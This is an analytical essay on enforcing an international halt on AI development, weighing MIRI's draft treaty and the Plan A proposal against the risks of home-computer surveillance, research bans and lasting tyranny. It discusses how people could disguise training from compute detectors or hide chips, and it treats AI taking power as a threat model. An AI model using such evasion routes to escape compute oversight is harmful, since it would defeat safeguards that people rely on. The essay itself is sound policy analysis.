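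In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) counted 109 state AI laws enacted by 1 July, many of them about chatbots and consumer protection.

US states that opposed home monitoring could obstruct it by refusing to help. In Printz v. United States (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not order local police to run background checks on handgun buyers for a federal programme. If a national detector flagged 100,000 homes and the states refused to let their officers take part, federal agents would have to search those homes themselves.

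## Whether the machinery of enforcement could produce lasting tyranny

Legal protections only help while governments respect them. In From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, Brian Chau writes that he thinks restrictions on AI would be unconstitutional, but he doesn't expect that to stop determined officials from trying to impose them. Critics who share this fear object to monitoring because of what a government could do with it, whether or not it also wrongs the people being monitored.

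To enforce a halt in homes, an authority would have to receive reports from hardware that owners could not override, and send police to the addresses identified. A system that reported only how hard graphics cards were working would be little use against a dissident, who can write a pamphlet on an old laptop. But an authority that could change what the hardware reported, or which programs it ran, could look for encrypted messages instead of AI training. If its powers covered every country, its opponents could not escape by leaving. A journalist who flees a dictatorship today can keep publishing because the police at home have no power abroad.

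### Belrose and the "Draconian measures" essay

Belrose opposed a global pause partly because she feared that a successful one would bring lasting tyranny. She also doubted that governments would ever agree to one, because each could gain wealth and military power by staying out or cheating. The two reasons are connected, since the more a country could gain by cheating, the more power an authority would need to stop it. Belrose gave tyranny only a few sentences and referred readers to other essays, including Matthew Barnett's on pauses that never end.

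*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, posted on LessWrong by thedavidsj, argues that the way governments enforce a slowdown determines whether it would avoid catastrophe and only briefly delay AI's benefits, as its supporters often suggest. According to the essay, whoever controlled the world's computing power would have great power over everyone else, and with democracies weakening, a leader might use it to stay in office for good. The author accepts that misaligned AI is a real risk, but explained on the Effective Altruism Forum, posting as dsj, that the main aim was to warn about a different one, that AI could help make authoritarian rule permanent.

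Halt advocates often compare AI chips to uranium, which governments already control. According to the essay, uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the power stations and ignore everybody who uses the electricity. AI chips have a huge range of uses, so an authority that wants to stop only the dangerous ones has to look at what users are doing. The author, who helped advise the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to do this without invading privacy and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

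That conclusion now looks too pessimistic for data centres. The sealed guarantee processors described earlier might work there, although nobody has built them at scale, and few private individuals own data-centre chips anyway. The uranium comparison fails more completely if ordinary graphics cards become dangerous, because the authority would then be controlling something more like electricity than uranium.

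### Why a global tyranny might last

*The totalitarian threat* (2008), economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, considers what could make tyranny permanent. Totalitarian governments control almost every part of life to try to change how people think and behave. The main ones of the twentieth century were fairly short-lived, but Caplan thinks they could have lasted much longer. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their governments were very secure even while millions of people starved.

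Their successors made the regimes less totalitarian. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms. Caplan thinks this happened mostly because freer countries existed alongside these regimes. Senior officials could see that people there were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but then it stops learning from the rest of the world and its neighbours may eventually overpower it. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so it could stagnate without that risk.

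Caplan gives a 5 percent chance that such a government will emerge in the next thousand years and last a thousand years or more. His estimate rises to 25 percent if the number of countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1 percent if the number doesn't fall. He admits that these figures involve guesswork.

Caplan expects better surveillance to help a regime catch dissidents, but not to make it last longer. He thinks the people who end such regimes are officials who have hidden their doubts, and a detector on a graphics card wouldn't find them. His argument therefore supports Belrose's fear of a global government much more than it supports a fear of monitoring itself.

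MIRI's draft would leave every country with its own government, so officials in a dictatorship could still see how people live elsewhere. But Caplan describes how a limited agency might grow. In his example, a global environmental authority with enough power to meet its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy and could eventually turn into a political union. An agency responsible for computing in every home would have a similarly wide reach. He also thinks totalitarianism becomes more likely whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger, and many halt advocates believe this.

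Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who imagined inspectors searching freezers for anthrax and asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers or their lives. Caplan calls this best-case thinking, since a world government might require great sacrifices and achieve little. Wright's inspectors would also be less intrusive than home-computer monitoring, because they would come only if evidence pointed to a particular freezer.

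Still, Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action. In a 2008 Econlib post, he says he has never lost a night's sleep worrying that crusades against global warming or asteroids might end in totalitarianism.

### Whether anyone proposes a surveillance state

In his title, Chau claims that nobody disagrees about the need for totalitarianism. His evidence is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), in which Anderljung and colleagues proposed rules for companies that develop the most advanced models. They worried that these models can have unexpected capabilities, are hard to make safe to use, and spread easily. Chau calls these three problems synonyms for freedom. This doesn't show that the researchers want totalitarianism, and he admits that their plan is aimed at AI and hardware companies and doesn't include normal users.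 His warning that governments can turn regulated companies against individuals, as he thinks they did with social media, is more convincing. A government could control a lot of AI use by pressuring a few companies, without monitoring people's homes.

In 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz also dismissed talk of a global surveillance state. He argued that advanced chips are so hard to make that governments could regulate them through a few bottlenecks in the supply chain. They could track the chips with technology already in every smartphone, and design the system to reveal information only when too many chips were in one place. Police could then apply for a warrant as usual. He thought that if this counted as a surveillance state, people were already living in one. But he conceded that in a few decades people might have to choose between restricting ordinary hardware and letting anyone in the world train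 a human-level AI.

A commenter answered that governments might not choose the version that protects privacy, and that monitoring would become more invasive if people learned to train models over the internet. The commenter also worried that a halt would give governments the means to ban minds they dislike. If machines come to do most of the thinking that matters, the commenter argued, a government that decides which machines may exist will control the most important resource on Earth. The commenter accepted that a halt might be necessary anyway, but wanted its supporters to be honest about this danger.

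Mowshowitz was right about what people were proposing in 2023, but his concession about ordinary hardware leaves room for the commenter's worry about what might come later. How much power a government gets over "minds" depends on the rule. A flat ban on large training runs applies to every model above a certain size, whatever opinions it would express. Case-by-case approval is riskier because an official could reject a model for political reasons and give a technical excuse. MIRI's draft would ban the largest runs and require case-by-case approval for medium-sized ones, which inspectors would also monitor to check that developers use only approved methods.

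A stricter rule can sometimes need less monitoring. Another commenter suggested banning computers, since the authorities would then only need to detect chip factories and data centres, and states would lose the computers that mass surveillance depends on. Few people would accept such a ban. Mowshowitz made a milder version of the point, saying that Yudkowsky's proposal to allow advanced chips only in registered data centres might make other surveillance unnecessary.

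### MIRI's comparison with the present course

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse parts of their agreement, including the centralised AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers. They think the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism, because a private company would probably build superintelligence with very little public oversight. If the company managed to make the system obedient, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, and little would stop them from making their rule permanent. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, similarly thinks that whoever controlled a superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else (interview with Greenberg, 2026, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*).

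Caplan's account partly supports this. He thinks totalitarianism could last if technology exposed hidden doubts, made people docile or kept a leader alive indefinitely. A superintelligence might be able to invent all of these technologies. It might also replace the officials and soldiers every ruler now depends on. But Caplan doubted that a country could use a breakthrough in AI to take over the world, because he didn't think it could keep the breakthrough to itself for long enough. Whether he was right depends largely on how fast AI could improve once it started improving itself.

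In its comparison, MIRI assumes that somebody will build an obedient superintelligence, which its own researchers consider unlikely with current methods. If they are right, the main danger of the present course is that AI will take power from everyone, and human tyrants are a secondary concern. The warning about one to ten people should matter more to someone like Belrose, who expects AI to do roughly what its developers want.

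Governments also have alternatives to both a halt and the present course. They could license developers, put independent auditors inside AI companies or control exports, and thedavidsj supports some measures of this kind. Scher and colleagues argue that nothing short of a halt would protect people from a misaligned superintelligence. They may be right, but that doesn't make a halt better for liberty than strong public oversight of AI companies. Oversight has dangers too. In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel criticised the idea of a government destroying companies that refuse to serve it, and he didn't accept that winning an election entitles a leader to carry out mass surveillance.

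A halt would also only postpone the question of who controls superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for ending the halt might be a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. The people running that project could hold much the same power as the one to ten people in a company. The delay would help if governments used it to build better institutions, as MIRI hopes, but if enforcement had weakened democracy, the project might end up with worse leaders.

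MIRI also answers that governments already ban dangerous technologies. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that one more ban would hardly change the power of the state, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. The ban would also stop governments from building a superintelligence themselves. But they would need to make other countries comply. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the same source, accepts that some might not see the danger, and that a treaty would therefore need real monitoring and enforcement. The nuclear precedent is reassuring about data centres, which inspectors can visit much as they visit enrichment plants, but it is much weaker evidence about homes, because nuclear inspectors have never had to check what ordinary families keep there.

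### Whether the safeguards would work in homes

Scher and colleagues think that shared control between countries, narrow legal powers and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse. All three work better in data centres than they would in homes.

Shared control relies on the rivalry between the United States and China to keep inspections of data centres honest, since each would want to know if the other were secretly training a forbidden model. In homes, the same rivalry might encourage excessive monitoring. China would complain if the United States monitored Americans too little, because one of them might train a dangerous model, but it would have no obvious reason to complain if they were monitored too much. The United States would have the same incentives when judging China's monitoring. A government that wanted to spy on its people could also say that the treaty required it. An independent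 court or privacy regulator with access to the system would protect people better than a rival government.

Narrow powers are easy to define for a list of registered buildings, because an inspector who turns up at a newspaper office instead of a data centre has plainly gone beyond the rules. If the rules cover every home, the address can't show that an inspector has overstepped, and the only limits left are on what the inspector may look at. Those limits would be strong if monitoring relied on a counter that can never report more than a yearly total, but weak if it relied on software that officials could update. The law itself might also expand. Scher and colleagues say that their restrictions on research may eventually have to cover other approaches to AI if those seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

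Transparency is harder still, because publishing how a detector works would help people evade it. Rahman and Tajdari's detector missed far more training once people who had studied it disguised their work. An authority would want to keep its methods secret, which would make it hard for people it flagged to challenge the evidence. It could still publish how many homes it flagged, how many it searched and how often it found a forbidden run. Those figures would show whether the system was useful, but not whether officials had chosen some targets for political reasons.

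### A comparison with invented numbers

thedavidsj describes the dispute as a disagreement about whether halt policies take bullets out of a revolver or add more. To compare the two, suppose that without a halt there is a probability a that AI destroys humanity or permanently takes power from it, and a probability c that a few people use AI to rule forever. A halt removes a share s of both dangers for good, but there is a probability t that enforcement itself leads to lasting tyranny. Let w be how bad lasting tyranny is compared with extinction, so that w = 1 means equally bad. The expected harm is

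without a halt: a + wc

with a halt: (1 − s)(a + wc) + wt

The halt is therefore better when

t < s(a/w + c)

The probabilities in the table are invented. The table treats tyranny and extinction as equally bad and ignores the small chance that a halt ends in both. In the last row, "without" means the government leaves home computers alone.

| Illustrative case | a | c | s | t | Risk without | Risk with | Halt is better if t is below |
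|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre halt, AI very dangerous | 20% | 5% | 50% | 2% | 25% | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| Data-centre halt, AI fairly safe, power stays dispersed | 1% | 1% | 50% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Data-centre halt, AI fairly safe, power concentrates | 1% | 10% | 50% | 2% | 11% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| Home monitoring, AI very dangerous | 20% | 5% | 20% | 10% | 25% | 30% | 5% |

The second and third rows both use a misalignment risk close to Belrose's own estimate, but the halt is the better choice in only one of them. With the other numbers fixed, the halt becomes the better choice once the chance that a few people take permanent control passes 3 percent. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe but finds MIRI's warning about one to ten people convincing could therefore support a data-centre halt out of fear of tyranny.

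In the last row, AI is as dangerous as in the first, but monitoring makes things worse because it removes less of that danger and is more likely to cause lasting tyranny. The 20 percent reduction is probably too high, because with several violators, at least one would probably evade the detector. Monitoring would be worthwhile in this example only if it removed more than 40 percent of the danger or if its risk of causing lasting tyranny fell below 5 percent.

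Caplan and thedavidsj both think tyranny could be worse than extinction. The verdicts in these examples are the same whether tyranny is twice as bad as extinction or half as bad, partly because there is a risk of tyranny with or without a halt.

A halt could even increase the danger from AI. Belrose argued that if governments paused AI but let chips keep improving, the available hardware would be at least 16 times faster after ten years. If they then lifted the pause all at once, AI might advance too suddenly for anyone to correct its mistakes. In that case the halt would be harmful even if enforcing it carried no risk of tyranny.

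The risk that enforcement leads to tyranny is the hardest number to estimate, but Caplan's figures offer a rough guide. He puts the risk of lasting totalitarianism about 25 percentage points higher in a world with one country than in a world that keeps all its present ones. On those figures, for enforcement to carry a 2 percent risk, the halt would have to make a single world government about 8 percentage points more likely. For a 10 percent risk, it would have to make one about 40 points more likely. Eight points seems high for a treaty that inspects data centres and leaves national governments in place. Forty might seem high even for home monitoring, but Caplan's figures don't cover a national government that used the same system to make its own rule permanent. No international body has ever monitored people's homes, so there is no record from which to estimate how often that would happen.

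## MIRI's reply: restrict research so that home computers need not be watched

A training threshold has to keep falling only if training methods keep improving. MIRI proposes restricting AI research to stop most of that improvement, so that home computers stay harmless and nobody has a reason to monitor them. These restrictions would limit what some people may study, teach and publish, but they would affect far fewer people than monitoring home computers would.

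### What MIRI accepts and what it rejects

MIRI accepts a good deal of intrusion. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and police to find the world's existing AI chips, using sales records, satellite images, electricity data, whistleblowers and interviews with people such as cooling-system installers. Police could pose as buyers or sellers to catch smugglers. A country that suspected another of hiding a project could request a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agreed, the suspected country would have to give inspectors access to the site within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile check people and vehicles leaving it.

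Few of these measures would affect ordinary homes. Scher and colleagues consider electricity data useful only for finding clusters of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, whose chips alone draw about seven megawatts. No country would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year, far too few to check households. Their timetable gives governments one day to register the largest clusters and two years to register the smallest ones the rules cover, and the entry for a single H100 is "Never".

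Tracking through firmware could go further, since from the first day any AI chip that received a performance or security update would also have to accept location tracking. Scher and colleagues think this would work mainly against individuals, because a government could probably defeat it. Owners could refuse the update, but they would then go without security fixes. The earlier draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It counts graphics chips and other hardware that can be repurposed for AI as AI chips, so a rule like this might cover gaming cards. A card's location reveals much less than what its owner does with it, but a government that meant to leave homes alone would have to exempt consumer cards.

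MIRI's researchers oppose monitoring consumer computers, which they call "certainly not morally desirable". Their judgment doesn't commit any government to leaving home computers alone if the research ban fails. Bourgon similarly told Greenberg in an interview that governments could try to prevent superintelligence with an international police state, but that "those are worlds that I don't want to live in". He thought a halt could work without watching everyone, because governments could stop the large training runs and a widely shared fear of the technology would discourage much of the rest.

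His example was germline engineering, which changes human genes in ways that children inherit. He said tens of thousands of people could do this work single-handedly, but scientists agreed not to, and the few who break the taboo lose their funding and their colleagues' respect.

*But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that people would lose something if they could own only about eight unmonitored H100s and if AI research were illegal. "It does not bring us joy to say it." The supplement argues for setting the limit low because a limit that is too high would kill everyone, while one that is too low would hamper a few people with interesting projects. This argument is persuasive partly because nine H100s cost at least $270,000 and hardly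 anyone owns that many. But the supplement also accepts that AI won't require enormous computing power forever, and if the safe limit fell to one gaming card, a cautious limit would affect almost every household.

### What the research ban would cover

MIRI's draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduce the computing power needed to train it. It also restricts work on better AI chips, on better ways to make them, and on decentralised training that could produce superintelligence outside monitored facilities. An international office would decide which of this research could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Countries would also have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned work. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance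 general capabilities.

Each country would need an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe, citing the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. They suggest that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be a sign of banned research.

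The earlier, stricter treaty draft restricted any improvement in the efficiency of frontier AI, any training method designed for consumer hardware and all research on AI other than machine learning. It also proposed monitoring researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". The November 2025 version drops "whereabouts" and restricts only larger improvements, which gives researchers more freedom but leaves more room for gradual progress.

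### How long the ban could postpone the problem

The earlier formula gives a sense of what the ban could achieve. Sixteen H100-equivalents is 80 times the computing power of a gaming card worth 0.2. The table shows how many years it would take to close that gap at different rates of progress. All the rates except the threefold one are illustrative, because nobody has measured how quickly methods would improve under a ban.

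| Yearly gain from better methods | Years if gaming cards stop improving | Years if gaming cards get 30% faster each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 1.3× | 16.7 | 8.4 |
| 1.1× | 46.0 | 12.3 |
| None | Never | 16.7 |

The last column shows that even if all research on training methods stopped, gaming cards that kept getting 30 percent faster each year would reach the limit in about 17 years. To postpone the problem for longer, governments would have to stop consumer hardware from improving too. MIRI's draft partly does this by restricting better AI chips and better ways to make them, and Scher and colleagues say the ban might later have to cover consumer hardware that is good at training AI.

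Freezing chip technology would affect many people who have nothing to do with AI. Scher and colleagues hope the research restrictions will do negligible damage outside the field, but they note that some of the processes used to make AI chips also produce smartphone chips. If improving those processes were banned, new phones, laptops and games consoles might stop getting much faster. That would be a real loss, but people could still use their computers in private and run whatever programs they liked.

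How much the ban would have to achieve depends on how fast methods would improve without it. If it removes a share q of progress, measured by the logarithm of the yearly rate, the wait becomes

years = ln(L / H) / ((1 − q) × ln(r))

where L is the starting limit, H is the home computer and r is the yearly rate without a ban. Removing three-quarters of progress makes the wait four times as long. At threefold progress, four years would become sixteen. But at tenfold progress, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the wait would grow only from 1.9 years to 7.6.

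The outlook is better if the capability that governments fear takes more computation to reach. Suppose again that it would take 10^27 FLOP with the starting year's methods. If gaming cards stopped improving and methods became 1.3 times as efficient each year, it would be about 46 years before one card could do the training in a year. At 1.1 times a year, it would be 126 years. If the cards improved by 30 percent a year, the waits would fall to 23 and 34 years. A research ban that works fairly well could therefore keep dangerous training out of homes for decades, which is about as long as MIRI thinks the halt might need to last.

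### Discoveries that a ban could miss

Even if average progress were slow, a sudden discovery could bring the schedule forward by years. Another advance as large as the transformer would cut the compute required 7.2-fold. That would take 1.8 years off the schedule if progress were threefold a year, 7.5 years if it were 1.3-fold, and almost 21 years if it were 1.1-fold, because the slower the progress, the more years of it the advance would replace. Two such advances would cover a factor of 52 out of the 80.

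The transformer's history shows how hard this could be to prevent. The eight researchers who introduced it in 2017 trained their larger model in three and a half days on one machine with eight graphics chips. That took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 1/400 of the amount that would require approval under MIRI's draft. The researchers were working on machine translation, which an official might well have classified as a permitted application.

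Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence agency would probably notice a large secret effort, but they admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape detection. They propose that countries set up secure channels for people who make a forbidden discovery by accident. This would help with honest researchers who recognise what they have found, but a small team might not realise how important its discovery was. Some of the transformer's advantage, for example, seems to appear only in large training runs. This partly helps MIRI's case, because a limit on training would make it harder to recognise and refine the best ideas.

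Small improvements could also add up. Suppose researchers in permitted fields published three methods a year, each reducing the compute needed for general-purpose training by a tenth. None would be large enough to break the rules, but together they would make training 1.37 times as efficient each year and close the 80-fold gap in about 14 years. Officials could prevent this by banning smaller improvements, but the ban would cover much more ordinary work.

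Still, a research ban can tolerate some violations. If a few scientists break it, the threshold has to fall sooner than planned, and inspectors who monitor medium-sized training runs might notice that models were becoming unexpectedly capable. Once one home computer can train a superintelligence, a single violation might cause the catastrophe the halt is meant to prevent. Bourgon's comparison with germline engineering is more convincing for research than for training at home, because a taboo that most people respect would slow research but couldn't be relied on to stop everyone from training a forbidden model.

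### Research in countries outside the agreement

Countries that refused to join could continue the research. In a LessWrong post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that these countries' work on chips and algorithms would shrink the clusters needed for dangerous AI. In the extreme case, better algorithms could cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing power, though the team thinks this would take a country with few chips many years. Meanwhile, its existing chips would wear out and the coalition would refuse to sell it new ones.

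The team's answer is to apply the ban abroad too, so a researcher who moved to a country outside the agreement would still risk arrest. Governments would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to such countries and would pay former AI developers to work on safer subjects. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994, which found peaceful work for Soviet nuclear scientists so that they would not help other countries build weapons. If these measures failed, coalition members could sabotage the foreign research or, as a last resort, destroy the hardware.

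These measures might stop a foreign government from training a superintelligence, but they would do less to keep its discoveries off home computers in other countries. A training method can be a few pages of mathematics and code, and if a foreign laboratory posted it online, anyone could download it. To keep it from their citizens, coalition governments would have to block websites or punish people for sharing the file. The research ban could then require some monitoring of what people read, which its supporters hope to avoid.

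### Other kinds of AI, and AI that does the research

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would fail if an approach that needed far less computing power than deep learning succeeded. Officials could extend the restrictions to candidates such as AI modelled on the brain and older methods based on explicit rules. But they would have to recognise the danger in time, and a few people with ordinary computers could pursue such projects unnoticed.

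The researchers also observe that today's models need far more data to learn than a human does. They take this as evidence of much more efficient methods, which supports their case for restricting research. It also suggests that the 80-fold gap is not very large compared with the gains still to be discovered. How many years the ban could gain would depend mostly on how hard those methods are to find, which nobody knows.

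A different problem would arise if AI models could do the research themselves. MIRI's draft lets people run existing models, including open-weight models at home. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that those models didn't obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgment is more than a year old, and a halt that began today would leave people with better models. If one of those models could invent more efficient training methods, interviewing human researchers would leave much of the research undetected.

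Scher and colleagues recognise this danger and say that controlling inference would take more invasive measures than controlling training. To control inference on a home computer, an authority would have to know what the owner was asking a model to do, which is more private than how hard a graphics card is working. This is one reason they want the halt to begin before such models exist. It also means the ban on research protects home privacy less the longer governments wait to adopt it.

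### Monitoring researchers instead of computer owners

If the ban works, relatively few people lose their privacy. Scher and colleagues expect that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, whereas billions own a computer or phone. Their more detailed estimates depend on whom one counts.

| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Probably hundreds |
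| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

Even 70,000 researchers would be fewer than the 100,000 innocent households that a detector with a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate would flag among 100 million computers. Officials would also know in advance whom to contact, so they wouldn't need to collect information about everyone else. Hadjimatheou's argument that checks are easier to justify when they enforce the rules of a particular activity applies much better to AI research than to owning a computer.

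But each researcher would lose more than a typical computer owner. The government would learn almost nothing about most people's lives from a graphics card that reported its yearly total. A former AI researcher might have to explain her current work to foreign officials in interviews, tell the authorities whenever she changed jobs and avoid certain countries. This could continue for years after she left the field, even if no one suspected her of a crime. Her home state could send someone to the interviews to prevent misconduct, but this would not help if that state was itself mistreating her.

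The list of people to watch could also grow. Chip engineers are not on it at first, but Scher and colleagues say that governments could add them if they were willing to pay for it. The lower estimates are also reassuring only while few people have the expertise to do the banned research. If millions of people beyond the recognised experts learned enough from good textbooks and AI tutors to do it, the authorities would have to either watch far more people or accept that they would miss some.

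Judged by its total effect on people, restricting tens of thousands of researchers seems clearly better than monitoring billions of computers, provided the restriction prevents the monitoring. But if rights are side constraints, a government can't justify wronging 10,000 researchers by saying that it might otherwise have wronged a billion households. Defenders of the ban would then have to show that researchers have no right to do this work, or that the danger is great enough to override that right.

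### The cost to free inquiry

A ban on teaching and publishing would restrict even people who never face an interview. A lecturer might have to drop part of a course, and a student who had a good idea at home might be unable to tell anyone but the authorities. In an emergency, officials could also change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, so a paper that was legal to write in March might be illegal to publish in April.

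Scher and colleagues cite precedents from American law. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out alone. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this kind of secrecy violates the First Amendment. American export rules also restricted private work on cryptography until 1996.

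These cases show that governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before, but they are weak evidence that restricting AI research would work. Hardly anyone has a lawful use for a hydrogen bomb design, and building one takes materials that are very hard to get. A more efficient training method would be useful to hospitals, software companies and students, and they could try it on computers they already own. In that respect AI research is more like cryptography, which spread widely despite the controls.

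A ban might slow the safety research that a halt is supposed to make time for. Some of that research requires experiments on capable models, and a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful. The earlier treaty draft would let the Executive Council, by a two-thirds vote, approve exceptions for safety evaluations. These would help, but researchers would have to explain in advance why an experiment was worth doing, and unusual ideas might have trouble getting approval.

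MIRI doesn't deny that these costs are serious. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and say they are not excited about it. They argue that it is necessary because AI improves through better methods as well as more computing power, so it would keep improving if a government limited only computing power. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow but concede that the ban may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

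The argument from necessity is strong for a halt that lasts decades but weaker for a short one. If the forbidden capability took 10^27 FLOP at the start and methods improved threefold a year, the compute needed would fall to the threshold of 10^24 FLOP in a little over six years, so a five-year halt could leave research unrestricted. If methods improved sixfold a year, it would reach the threshold in less than four years. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the danger a lot but might not be long enough to make superintelligence safe.

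It is harder to keep the ban narrow, as they hope to, because small improvements, consumer chips and research in neighbouring fields could help close the gap. Bourgon himself has acknowledged that restricting a technology can do harm. When Greenberg cited nuclear power as a technology that governments had slowed drastically, Bourgon agreed but called the result "kind of a tragedy", because people gave up huge benefits without good reason.

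Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with something milder than prison sentences and concentrate first on the funding and publication of research, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They also mention the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with DNA. Cutting off funding would probably stop much of the work now done in large companies, while leaving people free to think about and discuss AI. It would not stop a determined amateur, but an amateur's occasional discovery would cancel only part of the delay gained by the ban.

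## Plan A's reply: control the supply of chips, not their users

MIRI wants to stop training methods from improving, so that home computers stay harmless for decades. The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China, in July 2026. Plan A aims instead to make superintelligence safe before home computers become dangerous. Until then, governments would control the factories that make AI chips and the data centres that use them, and leave ordinary computers alone.

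### A slowdown with a planned end

*AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. It assumes that companies would otherwise build superintelligence in 2030, and describes how the two governments could delay it to 2040. AI would keep improving under a ceiling on capability that the governments raise together, until they pause in the mid-2030s with AIs about as good as the best human experts. Those AIs would work inside guarded data centres, partly on making superintelligence safe. MIRI's halt, by contrast, would stop large training runs at once and has no planned end date. The scenario was still under revision in late September, according to Timewell's guide to it (2026).

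Scott Alexander gives three reasons for the deadline in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He wrote some of the plan's text, so he is not a neutral judge, though he says the essay's opinions are his own. First, treaties tend to collapse. Second, inspectors would probably miss about 1.5 percent of existing AI chips, and a country that hid them might train a dangerous AI after a little more than a decade. Third, hardware and training methods keep improving. Once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, neither government could trust the other, because anyone could hide a few small supercomputers. Alexander thinks governments could cheaply slow this trend, but that stopping it might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown, so he would rather finish before either is needed.

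Alexander therefore agrees with the critics that a permanent limit on AI could lead to intrusive enforcement. His solution works only if the safety research succeeds on time, and nobody can promise that it will. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, write that the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers had not solved the problem. Plan A would then face much the same difficulty as MIRI's halt, but people would have faster hardware at home.

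The rising ceiling does give Plan A some extra time. As the ceiling rises, the AI that governments want to prevent becomes more capable, and training it may take as much computing power as before despite better methods. But this advantage would end when the governments paused in the mid-2030s.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog said the plan would replace the risk of superintelligence with "real-time universal monitoring of all compute". This overstates the proposal, because Plan A would not monitor home computers. It does include a plan in case consumer hardware becomes a problem.

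### The rules for phones and home computers

Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, linked together, according to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten. Even the Chinese government could hardly recruit that many machines in secret. Plan A therefore sees no need to restrict consumer devices at today's levels of production.

They worry about what would happen if AI made the economy grow very quickly and factories produced far more phones and computers. The hardware needed to train a frontier model would then be a smaller share of the total, and somebody might collect it without attracting attention. If production were on course to reach about twice its current level, the authors suggest that governments could do one or both of the following:

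- **Cap production.** Governments would limit how much consumer computing power manufacturers could make and issue permits for that amount. Manufacturers could buy and sell the permits, and customers would probably pay for them through higher prices.
- **Redesign the chips.** Manufacturers would make phone and laptop chips that cannot train AI. They could sell as many of these as they liked, even if a cap still applied to ordinary chips.

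Neither measure involves watching anyone. The manufacturer would need a permit no matter who bought the laptop, so governments would not have to record the buyer's name. Alexander says that nobody would take away existing devices or require a licence for new ones, and people who wanted an ordinary chip would pay what amounts to a tax. He expects the tax to be temporary, because manufacturers would eventually switch to the redesigned chips.

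He also suggests that governments might never need these measures if AI doesn't cause explosive economic growth. But by his own figures, consumer production would double by the mid-2030s at its current growth rate. The plan runs until 2040, so the restrictions could take effect even if the economy grew normally.

A more serious weakness of a trigger based on production is that better training methods also reduce the number of machines needed. If the world has ten billion phones and computers, training a frontier model today would take 500 million to a billion of them. The table shows how many machines it would take to train an equally capable model ten years from now if the machines got no faster. For example, if training methods became 1.3 times more efficient each year, the number would fall by a factor of about 14 over the ten years. The last column shows how long better methods would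 take to help a violator as much as doubling the hardware would.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Machines needed after ten years | Time to match a doubling of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 190 to 390 million | 7.3 years |
| 1.3× | 36 to 73 million | 2.6 years |
| 3× | 8,500 to 17,000 | 7.6 months |
| 6× | 8 to 17 | 4.6 months |

At threefold progress, a doubling of production would be the wrong trigger for governments to use, because a group with 17,000 computers could be dangerous even if factories were making no more of them than today. The trigger makes sense only if research slows to roughly the rates in the first two rows.

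Plan A does aim to slow research into better algorithms. Regulators would ban the most dangerous research, and Plan A predicts that companies would do less of the rest because they would have to publish their algorithms and could no longer profit from keeping them secret. Publication creates a risk, however, because a hobbyist could read about better training methods, which MIRI would make it illegal to share. The hobbyist would still lack the computing power to use most of them, so the plan depends heavily on keeping that power scarce.

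### Alexander's comparison with controlled medicines

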